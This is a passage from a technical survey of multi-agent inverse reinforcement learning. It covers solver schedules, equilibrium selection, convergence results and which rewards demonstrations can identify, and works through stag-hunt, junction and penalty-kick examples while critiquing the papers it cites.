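This error is barely visible in the fit. At θ = 0.82 the model predicts 6.7% instead of 7.1%, and the log-likelihood per choice is worse by only 0.0001. When players rarely choose A, they rarely collect θ, so their behaviour provides little information about its value. Even with 1,000 independent choices, sampling alone would give θ a standard error of about 0.35, roughly twice the error the solver introduced.

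Continuing from the previous policy also corrects a bad start in this example. From θ = 1.5 and p = 0.9, the solver begins at the high equilibrium, so the gradient lowers θ. When θ reaches 0.82, that equilibrium disappears, the policy moves to the low one, and θ rises to 1.

But continuing fails if the demonstrators play the middle equilibrium, choosing A half the time. While the solver follows the low equilibrium, the model predicts A too rarely, so θ rises until that equilibrium disappears at 1.82. The solver then jumps to the high equilibrium and the model predicts A too often, so θ falls until the high equilibrium disappears at 0.82 and the solver jumps back. This cycle repeats endlessly, and θ keeps passing through the correct value without settling there.

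A solver that finds roots directly, such as Newton's method, can follow the middle equilibrium, where the frozen and full gradients move θ in opposite directions. Along this equilibrium, a higher θ goes with less A, because players who value A more need a less favourable opponent to be indifferent. At θ slightly above 1, the model predicts slightly less A than the data contain, so the frozen gradient raises θ further from 1. The full gradient divides by 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which reverses the sign and moves θ back toward 1. Demonstrators who adapt to one another would probably not stay at this equilibrium for long, so an observer will more often need the low or the high one.

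### Guarantees for cooperative groups and for leaders

The multi-agent convergence theorems assume structure that rules out such jumps. Liu and Zhu, for example, assume cooperation in *Distributed Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Multi-agent Systems* (2022). The experts maximise the sum of their rewards and obey hidden constraints, such as places they must never enter. Several computers each hold some of the demonstrations and exchange estimates without sharing the data.

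The method's outer loop estimates the constraints, and its inner loop takes a fixed number $K$ of gradient steps on the reward weights under the current constraints. Because the experts share an objective, any given rewards and constraints determine one soft policy, so there is no equilibrium to select. The proof also requires the reward weights to be unique. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that linear rewards and constraints ensure this by making the inner problem strictly convex.

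Liu and Zhu prove that the computers' estimates converge to one another and approach a stationary point, up to an error that depends on $K$. The bound on this error shrinks very slowly, as $1/\sqrt{\log K}$. Halving it requires raising $K$ to the fourth power, for example from 100 steps to 100 million.

In practice, the method imitated experts better than this bound suggests. Liu and Zhu tested it on three experts crossing a 9-by-9 grid with obstacles, a game with more than 387 million combinations of states and actions. The learned policies earned between 1,873 and 1,891, compared with 2,003 for the experts. But convergence to a stationary point did not recover the reward, since the learned weights differed from the true ones by about 75% of the true weights' length.

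Two loops are too slow when new demonstrations keep arriving. *Learning Multi-agent Behaviors from Distributed and Streaming Demonstrations* (Liu and Zhu, 2023) updates the rewards and the constraints just once each per round. The rewards can now be neural networks, but the constraints must still be linear and the experts must still cooperate. Each round still takes more than one policy update, because it trains a policy for the current estimates with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This is faster than the older method, which trained a policy at every inner step.

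The theorem concerns the gradient of the fit to the most recent $l$ rounds of demonstrations. If step sizes shrink slightly faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ in round $n$, the gradient's average squared size over $N$ rounds falls at close to $1/\sqrt{N}$, down to a floor proportional to $1/l$. A two-loop version took 7.5 times as long to reach a 90% success rate in a simulation of two patrolling robots, and about 6.8 times as long with human-controlled simulated drones. The two-loop version's final success rate was a little higher with the patrols, at 98.5% against about 96%, and almost the same with the drones.

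The interactive method of Mao and colleagues does not require cooperation, since the two agents' rewards can differ in any way, but its gradient comes from the joint-choice model described earlier. It starts each inner loop from the previous reward estimate and converges at a rate of $1/\sqrt{K}$.

Another way to avoid jumps is to let one agent move first. Bergerault and colleagues study a leader who commits to a policy and a follower who gives a soft best response to it. The response is unique and varies smoothly with the follower's reward. Because the leader's policy is fixed before the follower responds, there is no chain of mutual responses that could cycle or settle in different places. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a similar structure for a leader who chooses side payments to several followers. In its gridworld experiments, the payments converged from three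 starting points.

These theorems don't cover selfish agents who choose separately and respond to one another simultaneously in a general-sum game. Goktas and colleagues do cover them, but only by holding the observed policies fixed, which avoids having to find an equilibrium while the rewards change.

### Zero-sum games and a test before each update

Zero-sum games allow real conflict without jumps. The earlier argument for a unique QRE also limits how far the QRE can move. Suppose that a reward update keeps a one-step game zero-sum and changes no expected payoff by more than δ. Write the same identity for the old QRE $p$ and the new QRE $q$. The terms for the players' effects on each other cancel as before, leaving only the change in payoffs, and it follows that

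$$\sum_i \mathrm{TV}(p_i, q_i) \le \lambda\,\delta,$$

where TV is the total variation distance. At λ = 3, changing payoffs by at most 0.01 can shift the two players' choice probabilities by at most 3 percentage points in total. In the coordination game, by contrast, an arbitrarily small change in θ near 0.82 moved the restarted solver's prediction from about 76% to 7%.

Wang and Klabjan (2018), in *Competitive Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, use zero-sum games with the Nash equilibrium and wait for the policies to catch up before touching the reward. Two players $f$ and $g$ compete, and the reward $R(s)$ of one is the loss of the other. The method looks for a reward under which the demonstrators do nearly as well as equilibrium players:

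$$\min_R\; \mathbb{E}_s\big[v^{f^*,\,g^E}(s; R) - v^{f^E,\,g^*}(s; R)\big] + \phi(R).$$

Here $v^{f,g}$ is $f$'s return when $f$ plays against $g$, the star marks equilibrium policies for $R$, and $E$ marks the demonstrators. The difference is the total the demonstrators lose by playing against equilibrium opponents. It need not reach zero, so the demonstrators can make mistakes. The term φ rules out the solution $R = 0$ and fixes the scale of the reward.

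The observer knows the demonstrators' actions only in recorded states. Wang and Klabjan therefore simulate trajectories in which a demonstrator chooses only the first action and the equilibrium policies choose all later ones. If no single departure from equilibrium loses much reward, the total loss from a series of departures is also limited.

The forward step trains each player against an opponent that is itself training to be a best response. The opponent gets most of the training steps, so that it stays close to the best response as the player changes. After every 1,000 iterations, the algorithm estimates

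$$v^{f_{\text{best}},\,g} - v^{f,\,g_{\text{best}}},$$

which is the total that the two players could gain by switching to best responses. If this is below a threshold of 3, the algorithm makes 20 reward updates. Otherwise it leaves the reward alone and continues training the policies.

The threshold is measured in units of the learned reward. Dividing that reward by 10 also divides the gap by 10, which could let poor policies pass the test. The term φ therefore has to keep the reward's scale steady for the threshold to stay comparable throughout the run. The test also relies on trained opponents to find the possible gains, so weak opponents would make the gap look too small.

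Wang and Klabjan tried the method on a chasing game, in which two predators pursue two prey on a 5-by-5 grid. The predators' reward is minus the distance from the more isolated prey to its nearest predator. The game has 390,625 states, and each side chooses among 25 pairs of moves. The demonstrations were 32,000 short trajectories of near-equilibrium play in which each animal made a wrong move 10% of the time. The learned reward correlated strongly with the true one, and the learned policies performed about as well as equilibrium policies under the true reward. The possible gain from switching to a best response stayed small for most of training.

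Wang and Klabjan prove that when a policy is a table of probabilities, every local maximum of a player's worst-case return is a global maximum. This supports convergence of the forward step for a fixed reward, but the proof does not cover neural policies or the alternation between policy and reward updates.

All Nash equilibria of a zero-sum game give the same value, but the objective can still depend on which one the solver finds, because the demonstrators may not be playing an equilibrium. Suppose $f$ can choose between a row whose payoff is always 0 and a row whose payoff is 0 or 1 depending on $g$'s action. Both rows guarantee $f$ at least 0, so both are equilibrium choices. But their payoffs differ against a demonstrator who mistakenly picks the action that gives 1 in the second row. A QRE avoids this ambiguity because it is unique.

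### Choosing a schedule and a starting point

For a team or a zero-sum game with soft choices, the main question is how much computation to use, and a few policy steps per reward update are a sensible default. If each step multiplies the remaining error by $c$, cutting the error to a tenth takes about 4 steps at $c$ = 0.55 and 22 at $c$ = 0.9. Near a point where an equilibrium disappears, $c$ approaches 1 and no fixed number of steps is enough. In the coordination game at θ = 0.82, the solver restarted at 0.9 needs more than 100 steps to get past the place where the high equilibrium used to be, and if it stopped too early it would return an equilibrium that doesn't exist.

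Adjusting the number of solver steps during the run is therefore safer. Every so often, the observer can hold the rewards fixed, continue solving, and see whether the gradient changes. If it does, either the policies need more steps or the reward steps are too large. If the gradient keeps oscillating, the solver is probably cycling and needs smaller policy moves. Wang and Klabjan's gap is another check, best expressed as a fraction of the typical return so that the scale of the reward doesn't matter.

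Neither check detects the wrong equilibrium. If the gap is adapted to include the entropy bonus, the low and high equilibria of the coordination game would each pass both checks.

In general-sum games, the solver's starting point needs as much care as the schedule. Continuing from the previous policy saves computation and, if the reward steps are small, usually keeps the solver on the same equilibrium. But the same rewards can then lead to different predictions depending on the path θ took. The observer should save the final policies along with the rewards, since the rewards alone may not reproduce the fit.

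Starting every solve from a policy cloned from the demonstrations avoids this dependence on the path. In the coordination game, a solver that always starts at 7.1% reaches the low equilibrium for every θ up to 1.82, and the loop again finds θ = 1. This works less well with sparse data, because a noisy clone may start the solver on the wrong side of the middle equilibrium.

Running the algorithm with different random seeds can expose the problem, but only if the seeds vary the solver's starting policies as well as the initial rewards. With restarts at 0.9, every run in the example would end near 0.82 whatever its initial θ, and the agreement between runs would look reassuring. A more useful test is to solve the game with the final rewards from several different starting policies and compare the predictions. At θ = 1, starts on either side of 0.5 lead to players who choose A 7% or 93% of the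 time, so the fitted rewards need an equilibrium selection rule to give a single prediction.

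## Which rewards the demonstrations can determine

A loop can converge, follow the right equilibrium and reproduce every recorded action, yet still return the wrong rewards, because different rewards can imply the same behaviour. Such rewards cannot be told apart, however many recordings there are. This happens even with one agent, when rewards differ only by a constant, rescaling or shaping. With several agents, a larger source of ambiguity is that the recordings show only how each agent acts against what the others happened to do.

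### One equilibrium of a stag hunt

The letters below stand for player 1's payoffs in the stag hunt described earlier, and player 2's are the mirror image:

| | Player 2: Stag | Player 2: Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: Stag | A | C |
| Player 1: Hare | B | D |

As before, A = 3, D = 1 and B = C = 0. Suppose the demonstrators always hunt stag together. For this to be a Nash equilibrium, A must be at least as large as B for each player, and that is the only requirement. As Freihaut and Ramponi point out, C and D can take any values, because player 1 never faced a partner who hunted hare. All of these games therefore fit the recordings perfectly:

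| A, B, C, D | Nash equilibria without randomising |
|---|---|
| 3, 0, 0, 1 (the true payoffs) | Both Stag; both Hare |
| 2, 0, 0, −1 | Both Stag |
| 2, 2, −1, −10 | Both Stag; one Stag and one Hare |
| 0, 0, 0, 0 | Every combination |

With the payoffs in the second row, Stag is always the better choice, so the equilibrium where both agents choose Hare disappears. The original game is about choosing the same action, but with the payoffs in the third row, choosing different actions is also stable. Agents who solve that game might end up with one choosing Stag and the other Hare. Under the true payoffs, the agent choosing Hare could then gain 3 by switching to Stag.

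In a game with several steps, such a mistake can do much more harm. Freihaut and Ramponi prove the result about large Nash gaps mentioned earlier using a game in which two players first choose between two meeting points. If they choose the same one, they get 2 or 3 immediately and 1 at every later step. If they miss each other, they get nothing at any step. After seeing them meet at one of the points, an observer can fit rewards under which both ways of missing each other are also equilibria. Agents who pick one of these three equilibria at random miss each other two times out of three. When they miss, either agent could gain at least 11 by switching if γ = 0.9, where the highest possible return is 12.

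Freihaut and Ramponi also define a stricter set, containing only rewards under which *every* equilibrium of the true game is still an equilibrium. In the stag hunt, the hare equilibrium requires D ≥ C, and the equilibrium in which each player hunts stag a quarter of the time requires A − B = 3(D − C). Together these conditions determine the payoff differences up to scale. But to use this set, the observer would have to know all the game's equilibria without knowing its payoffs.

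### The feasible set in a Markov game

The same reasoning applies in every state of a longer game. Suppose the demonstrators play a Nash equilibrium without randomising, and write $a^*_{-i}$ for what the agents other than $i$ do in state $s$. A reward is in the feasible set if there are functions $V_i$ and $g_i$ such that, for every action $a_i$,

$$R_i(s, a_i, a^*_{-i}) = V_i(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a_i, a^*_{-i})\, V_i(s') - g_i(s, a_i).$$

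Here $V_i(s)$ is agent $i$'s return from state $s$ when everyone plays as recorded, and it can be any function. The term $g_i(s, a_i)$ is the return the agent loses by choosing $a_i$ once and then going back to the recorded play. It must be zero for the recorded action and can be any non-negative number for the others. Rewards for joint actions in which some *other* agent departs from the recorded play can take any value. With four agents and five actions each, the formula restricts 5 of an agent's 625 rewards in each state.

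The formula in Freihaut and Ramponi's appendix is stricter because it also sets the reward to $V_i(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[V_i(s')]$ whenever another agent departs from the recorded play. That cannot be right, because in the stag hunt it would force C and D to equal A. This would exclude the true payoffs and contradict their own example, which leaves C and D free.

If the demonstrators randomise, the condition applies to rewards averaged over the other agents' actions. All the actions that agent $i$ sometimes takes must then be equally good on average.

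### Shaping with several agents

The terms with $V_i$ in the formula are reward shaping with $\Phi_i = -V_i$. In a game, each agent can have its own function $\Phi_i$. The added terms cancel as they do with one agent, so agent $i$ ranks its own policies as before, whatever policies the other agents use. The Nash equilibria, QREs and Nash gaps all stay the same, so an observer cannot determine the $\Phi_i$ from data about equilibria, even after seeing every equilibrium of the game.

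Knowing how the agents' rewards are related reduces this freedom. If the observer knows that the game is zero-sum, the two players' $\Phi$ functions must be negatives of each other, up to a constant. Teammates who share a reward must also share $\Phi$.

Shaping can affect which actions are best once the transition rule changes, if the reward depends only on the state and the actions. Suppose that turning left leads a driver to road X and turning right leads to road Y. With γ = 0.9, a fitted reward might include a false bonus of 10 for being on X and a false penalty of 9 for turning left. These cancel, since 0.9 · 10 − 9 = 0. If roadworks then swap the two turns, turning left still incurs the penalty of 9, but turning right now leads to the bonus, which is worth 0.9 · 10 = 9 after discounting. The false terms therefore favour turning right by 18.

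A sensible choice of rewards from the feasible set can still transfer better than copied behaviour. Freihaut and Ramponi tested this with two agents heading for different goals on a 3-by-3 grid. They chose rewards that penalised departures from the recorded equilibrium as heavily as possible, then changed the grid and solved the game again. Behaviour cloning did better on the original grid when data was scarce, and it still did reasonably well after a change that made moving up from some squares succeed only half the time. But when an obstacle was added on the recorded path, the cloned agent never reached its goal, while the agents that used the inferred rewards found another route.

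### More data estimate the set but do not shrink it

The observer usually has to estimate the feasible set from estimates of the transitions and policies. Freihaut and Ramponi count the samples needed to make the estimated set accurate. For every reward in the true set, the estimated set must contain a reward whose equilibria have a Nash gap of at most ε under that true reward. Every reward in the estimated set must also have such a counterpart in the true set, which prevents the observer from simply declaring every reward feasible.

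They assume a simulator that can draw a next state for any state and joint action. For a Nash equilibrium without randomising, the number of samples that suffices is, up to logarithmic factors, of order

$$\frac{\gamma^2 R_{\max}^2\, |S| \prod_i |A_i|}{(1-\gamma)^4\, \varepsilon^2},$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward. Almost all of these samples go into learning the transitions. The policies need very little data, because it is enough to see each agent act once in every state. Each additional agent with five actions multiplies the number by five, and halving ε multiplies it by four.

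For two players in a QRE, the bound has the same form with an extra factor of $1/\Delta^4$, where $\Delta$ is the probability of the rarest action. If that probability is 5%, the factor is 160,000. The $\gamma^2$ is misleading here because it implies that the observer needs no data in a one-step game, where $\gamma = 0$, but the observer would still have to estimate how often each player chooses each action.

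### What noisy choices reveal

A QRE gives the observer equations where a Nash equilibrium gives mostly inequalities. Take two players with policies μ and ν. Rearranging the QRE formula for player 1 gives

$$\frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{\mu(a' \mid s)} = \sum_b \nu(b \mid s)\,\big[Q_1(s,a,b) - Q_1(s,a',b)\big].$$

The log ratio of two action probabilities measures how much better one action is than the other, averaged over what player 2 does. In a one-step game, $Q_1$ is the payoff itself. With several steps and an entropy bonus, the averaged reward is

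$$R^{\nu}(s,a) = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \mu(a \mid s) + V(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} P^{\nu}(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s'),$$

where $P^\nu$ is the induced transition rule and $V$ can again be any function. So the observer can determine the averaged reward up to shaping, while the individual rewards inside the average remain unknown.

The demonstrations give fewer equations than there are unknown payoffs. If player 1 has $m$ actions and player 2 has $n$, player 1 has $mn$ payoffs in each state. Player 1's choice probabilities add up to one, so they give only $m - 1$ independent equations. With five actions each, there are 4 equations for 25 payoffs.

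In the true stag hunt with λ = 1, there is one QRE, in which each player hunts stag 94% of the time. Its log ratio gives

$$0.94\,(A - B) - 0.06\,(D - C) = 2.76.$$

The true differences, A − B = 3 and D − C = 1, satisfy this equation, as do the pairs (2.94, 0) and (3.25, 5). The last pair gives a game with another QRE, in which both players hunt hare about 99% of the time. The true game has no such equilibrium at λ = 1. An observer who fitted this pair would match the recordings perfectly but might predict that the same players could end up hunting hare.

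The equation rules out some games that the Nash condition allowed. For one player choosing Stag and the other Hare to be a Nash equilibrium, neither A − B nor D − C can be positive, and the equation then requires D − C to be about −46 or lower. Even a loose limit on the size of the payoffs excludes such a large difference. This helps explain the results of an experiment in which Freihaut and Ramponi fitted feasible rewards to their meeting-point game 10,000 times for each kind of demonstration. Rewards fitted to QRE demonstrations created no new pure-strategy equilibria and correlated better with the true rewards than those fitted to Nash demonstrations.

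### Two players with different rationality

A second equation can come from the other player if the observer knows that both have the same payoff table. In Freihaut and Ramponi's early version of the paper, from February 2025, player 1 has λ = 0.5 and player 2 has λ = 1. They hunt stag 78% and 89% of the time, so each faces a different mixture of opponents' actions:

$$0.89\,(B - A) + 0.11\,(D - C) = \tfrac{1}{0.5} \ln \tfrac{0.22}{0.78} = -2.53,$$

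$$0.78\,(B - A) + 0.22\,(D - C) = \ln \tfrac{0.11}{0.89} = -2.09.$$

The solution is B − A ≈ −2.97 and D − C ≈ 1.03, close to the true −3 and 1. (The early version leaves out the minus sign and defines λ as a temperature, but its probabilities are consistent only with λ as rationality.) If both players had the same λ and chose Stag equally often, the two equations would be identical.

These estimates are sensitive to small measurement errors. If the observer measured player 1's frequency as 79% instead of 78%, the same calculation would give A − B = 3.26 and D − C = 2.33, more than twice the true value. An error of one percentage point is normal even with 1,000 recorded encounters. D − C is so sensitive because it matters only when the partner hunts hare, which is rare. Freihaut and Ramponi's general bound on the error in a reward also grows as the relevant opponent action becomes rarer.

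Even with perfect data, the equations contain only the differences in reward between player 1's own actions. Adding 100 to both A and B would not change anyone's choices in this one-step game, so the recordings cannot show how much player 1 benefits from having a partner who hunts stag. This doesn't affect predictions of the game, but it matters if someone wants to use the inferred rewards to decide which outcome is best for the players.

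### Changing the opponent

In a longer game, the averaged reward still contains the unknown $V$. For a single agent, observing behaviour under the same reward in two environments can remove this ambiguity. Freihaut and Ramponi note that a new opponent can take the place of a new environment, because it changes the transitions the agent faces.

Suppose player 1 has the same averaged reward against two opponents, $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, and responds to each with soft choices $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$. Writing the averaged reward in both ways gives, for every state and action,

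$$V_1(s) - \gamma_1 \sum_{s'} P^{\nu_1}(s' \mid s,a)\,V_1(s') - V_2(s) + \gamma_2 \sum_{s'} P^{\nu_2}(s' \mid s,a)\,V_2(s') = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\mu_2(a \mid s)}{\mu_1(a \mid s)}.$$

The unknowns are the $2|S|$ values of $V_1$ and $V_2$. If the matrix that multiplies them has rank $2|S| - 1$, the reward is determined up to an additive constant. An observer who has only estimates of the transitions can still check this condition if the matrix's second-smallest singular value is large compared with the estimation error.

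The difficult assumption is that both opponents give the same averaged reward. It holds if an agent's reward doesn't depend on the others' actions, but fails at the junction, where going becomes less attractive to A the more often B goes.

### Rewards with a separate term for each player

If the reward is separable, $R(s,a,b) = u(s,a) + w(s,b)$, the difference in reward between two of player 1's actions does not depend on what player 2 does. In a one-step game, player 1's log ratios therefore give all the differences in $u$, and these apply against any opponent. However, as described earlier, a separable reward cannot represent the junction as a one-step game.

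The term $w$ is harder to recover. Freihaut and Ramponi state that data from two settings can identify the whole separable reward up to a constant if a rank condition holds. But if player 2 has the same policy in both settings, only the average of $w$ over that policy enters the equations, so the individual values of $w$ stay unknown.

If player 2's policies differ, the stated condition cannot hold. For example, driver B might go half the time in one setting and a quarter of the time in the other, whatever the state. If we add 4 to A's reward whenever B goes and subtract 1 at every step, A's averaged reward rises everywhere by ½ · 4 − 1 = 1 in the first setting and by ¼ · 4 − 1 = 0 in the second. Neither change affects A's behaviour, so the observer cannot tell whether A likes it when B goes. A similar example exists for any two policies of player 2.

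### Linear rewards in zero-sum games

In a zero-sum game, player 2's choices supply further equations about the same payoffs. A one-step game then has $m - 1$ equations from player 1 and $n - 1$ from player 2. The payoff table has $mn - 1$ unknowns, excluding the additive constant, so there are $(m-1)(n-1)$ too few equations. A separable payoff has exactly $m + n - 2$ unknowns, which the equations determine, but then neither player's best action depends on the other's.

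Features allow the players to interact while keeping the number of unknowns small. Liao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*, write player 1's payoff as $\theta^\top \phi(a,b)$, with $d$ known features and unknown weights θ. Player 2's payoff is minus this. The QRE conditions become linear in θ:

$$\sum_b \nu(b)\,[\phi(a,b) - \phi(1,b)]^\top \theta = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\mu(a)}{\mu(1)}, \qquad \sum_a \mu(a)\,[\phi(a,1) - \phi(a,b)]^\top \theta = \frac{1}{\lambda} \ln \frac{\nu(b)}{\nu(1)}.$$

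Action 1 is an arbitrary reference action for each player. Stacking the equations gives $X\theta = y/\lambda$, where $X$ depends on the features and policies, and $y$ lists the log ratios. The weights $\theta$ are unique exactly when $X$ has rank $d$.

A penalty kick makes a small example. The kicker and the goalkeeper each choose left or right. The kicker gets 0 if the goalkeeper guesses correctly, and otherwise $g_L$ for a goal on the left or $g_R$ for one on the right. With $g_L = 2$, $g_R = 1$ and λ = 1, the kicker aims left 52.2% of the time and the goalkeeper dives left 63.8% of the time. An observer who knows λ and these frequencies can write

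$$0.362\,g_L - 0.638\,g_R = \ln\tfrac{0.522}{0.478} = 0.088, \qquad 0.522\,g_L - 0.478\,g_R = \ln\tfrac{0.638}{0.362} = 0.567,$$

and solve for $g_L = 2.00$ and $g_R = 0.99$. The kicker's choices alone would have given only the first equation.

Whether the rank condition holds depends on the behaviour as well as the features. If the two goals were equally valuable, both players would choose each side half the time, and both equations would reduce to $g_L = g_R$. The observer would learn that the goals have the same value, but not what that value is.

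The condition also fails if some combination of the features has the same value for every joint action, because adding it to the payoff changes nobody's choices. So when the method finds a unique answer, this is partly because the observer chose features that cannot express an added constant. In a Markov game, the features must also be unable to express a term that depends only on the state, which rules out shaping by assumption.

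### The estimator and its errors

Liao and colleagues estimate the policies by counting how often each action occurs, insert these frequencies into $X$ and $y$, and solve for θ by least squares. There is no loop and no equilibrium to compute. With $N$ recorded encounters, they prove that with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the squared error of the whole payoff table is at most of order

$$\frac{m^2 + n^2 + (m+n)\ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

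The error itself therefore shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$, so halving it takes four times as many encounters. This result assumes that the rank condition holds and that the counted frequencies are accurate even for the rarest action. In a simulated game where one player had 4 actions, the other had 6, and two weights were unknown, the errors shrank at about this rate as $N$ rose from 1,000 to a million.

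When the rank condition fails, the method returns a set of weight vectors instead of a single estimate. The set contains every θ, up to a chosen size, that satisfies the equations within a tolerance that shrinks as $1/N$. Liao and colleagues prove that this set approaches the true feasible set at a rate of $1/\sqrt N$. An observer who needs a single answer can take the smallest vector, though the data don't favour it over the others.

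They also simulated a game with six actions per player and six weights that the behaviour did not fully determine. With more data, the QRE computed from the estimated payoffs converged to the true QRE, but the estimated payoffs did not converge to the true payoffs. Testing predicted behaviour in the same game would not have revealed this error.

For Markov games with a fixed last step, the method first estimates $Q$ at every step from that step's choices. The reward is then $Q$ minus the discounted expected value of the next state, which requires an estimate of the transitions. To determine the reward at one step, the rank condition must hold at that step and at all later ones. Liao and colleagues tested this on a simulated game with four states, five actions per player and six steps:

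| Sample size | Error in the rewards | Error in the predicted policies |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.46 | 0.0071 |
| 20,000 | 1.90 | 0.0051 |
| 50,000 | 1.56 | 0.0033 |
| 100,000 | 1.44 | 0.0024 |

The policy error falls by about two thirds across the table, as the $1/\sqrt N$ rate predicts. The reward error falls by only 41%, and doubling the data from 50,000 to 100,000 lowers it by 8%. The reward errors alone would not establish that the method is consistent, though Liao and colleagues take the results as confirming it. The experiment used an arbitrary member of the estimated set each time, which may account for some of the remaining error.

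Counting frequencies also requires enough visits to every state. For sparser data, Liao and colleagues fit each player's policy as a logistic function of known features, which pools evidence across states. The guarantee then covers the average error over the states the players usually visit, so the inferred rewards can still be inaccurate in states they rarely visit.

### When λ is unknown

All these calculations assumed a known λ, but in practice the observer rarely knows it. As with one agent, the behaviour determines only the product λθ. The penalty takers above could have λ = 1 and goals worth 2 and 1, or λ = 10 and goals worth 0.2 and 0.1.

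*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) estimates both $\theta$ and $\lambda$ by assuming that the length of the weight vector, $\|\theta\|$, equals a known number $C$, which fixes the scale of the rewards. The pair $(\theta, \lambda)$ is then unique if and only if $X$ has rank $d$ and the players do not choose all their actions equally often.

The estimator has two steps. Least squares gives an estimate $\hat z$ of λθ, and the assumed length separates the two factors:

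$$\hat\lambda = \frac{\|\hat z\|}{C}, \qquad \hat\theta = \frac{\hat z}{\hat\lambda}.$$

In the penalty example, λθ is (2, 1), which has length 2.24. An observer who assumes $C = 1$ gets $\hat\lambda = 2.24$ and values goals at 0.89 on the left and 0.45 on the right. The true λ is 1, but the observer correctly finds that a goal on the left is worth twice as much as one on the right. Virk and colleagues prove that when the assumed $C$ is correct, the errors in the weights and in the temperature, 1/λ, both shrink as $1/\sqrt N$.

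A wrong $C$ multiplies all the rewards by the same factor and divides λ by it, so their product is unchanged. Predictions of behaviour therefore do not depend on $C$, as long as the players' rationality stays the same. In simulations with 20 actions per player and eight weights, Virk and colleagues varied the assumed length from a tenth to ten times the true length, and the direction of the estimated weights stayed accurate throughout.

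The estimated λ is meaningful only relative to the assumed payoff scale. If the estimate is 2 for one pair of players and 1 for another, the first pair may be more careful, or the stakes in their game may be higher. To tell which, the observer needs a payoff whose size is known from elsewhere, such as a fine or a cash prize. The method also assumes that both players share one λ. The stag hunters with λ = 0.5 and λ = 1 would violate that assumption, and estimating a separate λ for each player would add an unknown without adding an equation.

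## Collecting demonstrations that reveal more about the rewards

Much of the ambiguity about rewards arises because the demonstrations cover too few situations. An observer who can watch the agents interact with different partners, or act as a partner, can collect demonstrations that are consistent with fewer reward functions.

### Why a second opponent helps

At the junction, driver A gets 0 for waiting, $g = 2$ for going when B waits, and $-c = -8$ for going when B also goes. Suppose the observer knows that λ = 1 but doesn't know $g$ or $c$. If B goes with a probability $q$ that A knows, the log ratio from the previous section gives one weighted average of the two payoffs:

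$$\ln \frac{P(\text{A goes})}{P(\text{A waits})} = (1-q)\,g - q\,c.$$

When B goes 20% of the time, A goes half the time, so $0.8g - 0.2c = 0$ and any values of $g$ and $c$ with $c = 4g$ fit. When a different B goes 10% of the time, A goes 73% of the time, so $0.9g - 0.1c = 1$. Only $g = 2$ and $c = 8$ satisfy both equations.

Some second opponents are more useful than others. These are the standard errors after 500 encounters with the first B and 500 with a second:

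| The second B | A goes | Standard error of $g$ | Standard error of $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes 10% of the time | 73% | 0.22 | 1.14 |
| Always waits | 88% | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| Goes 40% of the time | 12% | 0.23 | 0.61 |
| Always goes | 0.03% | no usable estimate | no usable estimate |

If B goes 10% of the time, it is too similar to the first B. A B that always goes is very different, and would make A's log odds exactly $-c$. But A would then go only about once in 3,000 encounters, so it would probably wait in every one of 500 encounters. A useful opponent changes the weights on the payoffs but leaves A undecided enough to choose both actions.

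### Watching the same agents in different groups

Sometimes this variety arises without any experiment, for example when staff rotate between shifts. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, use it to separate what agents want for themselves from how much they care about others. In a group of $n$ agents, they write agent $i$'s reward as

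$$R_i(s,a) = r_i(s,a_i) + \frac{\kappa_i}{n-1} \sum_{k \ne i} r_k(s,a_k).$$

Here $r_i$ is the agent's *intrinsic reward* and $\kappa_i$ is its altruism level. An agent with $\kappa_i = 0$ is selfish, one with $\kappa_i = 1$ gives the others' average reward as much weight as its own, and one with a negative $\kappa_i$ is rewarded when the others do badly. If every agent has $\kappa_i = -1$, the game is zero-sum, and if every agent has $\kappa_i = n-1$, they share one team reward.

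An agent's intrinsic reward doesn't depend on the other agents' actions, so altruism would have no effect on behaviour in a one-step game. It matters over several steps, because one agent's actions can lead to a state where another gets a high reward.

Suppose a cook's behaviour implies that fetching an onion is worth 2.5 to the cook, and the onion is worth 4 to the cook's partner. The cook may be selfish and enjoy fetching onions, with an intrinsic reward of 2.5. Or the cook may have an intrinsic reward of 0.5 and an altruism level of 0.5. The cook may even dislike the job, with an intrinsic reward of −1.5 and an altruism level of 1. The behaviour would be the same in all three cases, so recordings of this pair cannot show which explanation is correct.

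Now the cook works with a partner who values the onion at only 1, and fetching it turns out to be worth 1 to the cook. The intrinsic reward plus $4\kappa$ is 2.5, and the intrinsic reward plus $\kappa$ is 1, so the intrinsic reward and $\kappa$ are both 0.5. In practice, the observer also has to infer the partners' values of 4 and 1 from the partners' own behaviour.

Villin and Dimitrakakis prove a general version for $n+1$ agents who play QREs with a known λ. The observer can determine every altruism level exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant if each agent appears in two groups and the groups differ enough to satisfy a rank condition like the one for two opponents in the previous section. Three groups can be enough. For three cooks who work in pairs, the observer would watch each pair.

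The theorem omits a necessary condition, that the partners' rewards depend on what happens. If the cook's partners were equally happy whatever happened, the cook's concern for them could not affect anyone's behaviour, even if the partners behaved differently enough to satisfy the rank condition. The paper also makes the mistake, discussed earlier, of treating the QRE as unique in every game. The identification argument doesn't need uniqueness because it starts from observed policies, but an algorithm that has to predict those policies does need it.

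### Two Bayesian methods and their results

Villin and Dimitrakakis propose two methods for combining recordings from several groups. Both start with a prior over intrinsic rewards, altruism levels and λ, then sample values that fit the recordings.

The *direct reward posterior* (DRP) computes a QRE in each group for every candidate set of rewards and scores the candidate by the probability of the recorded actions under those QREs. This is the full loop in Bayesian form, so it takes a lot of computation. The score can also depend on which QRE the solver finds.

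The *policy-oriented reward posterior* (PORP) first samples plausible policies for each group from the recordings alone. It then favours rewards under which these policies are close to an equilibrium. One way to measure closeness is the Nash gap with an entropy bonus, which requires a best response for every agent. The *policy stability gap* is cheaper:

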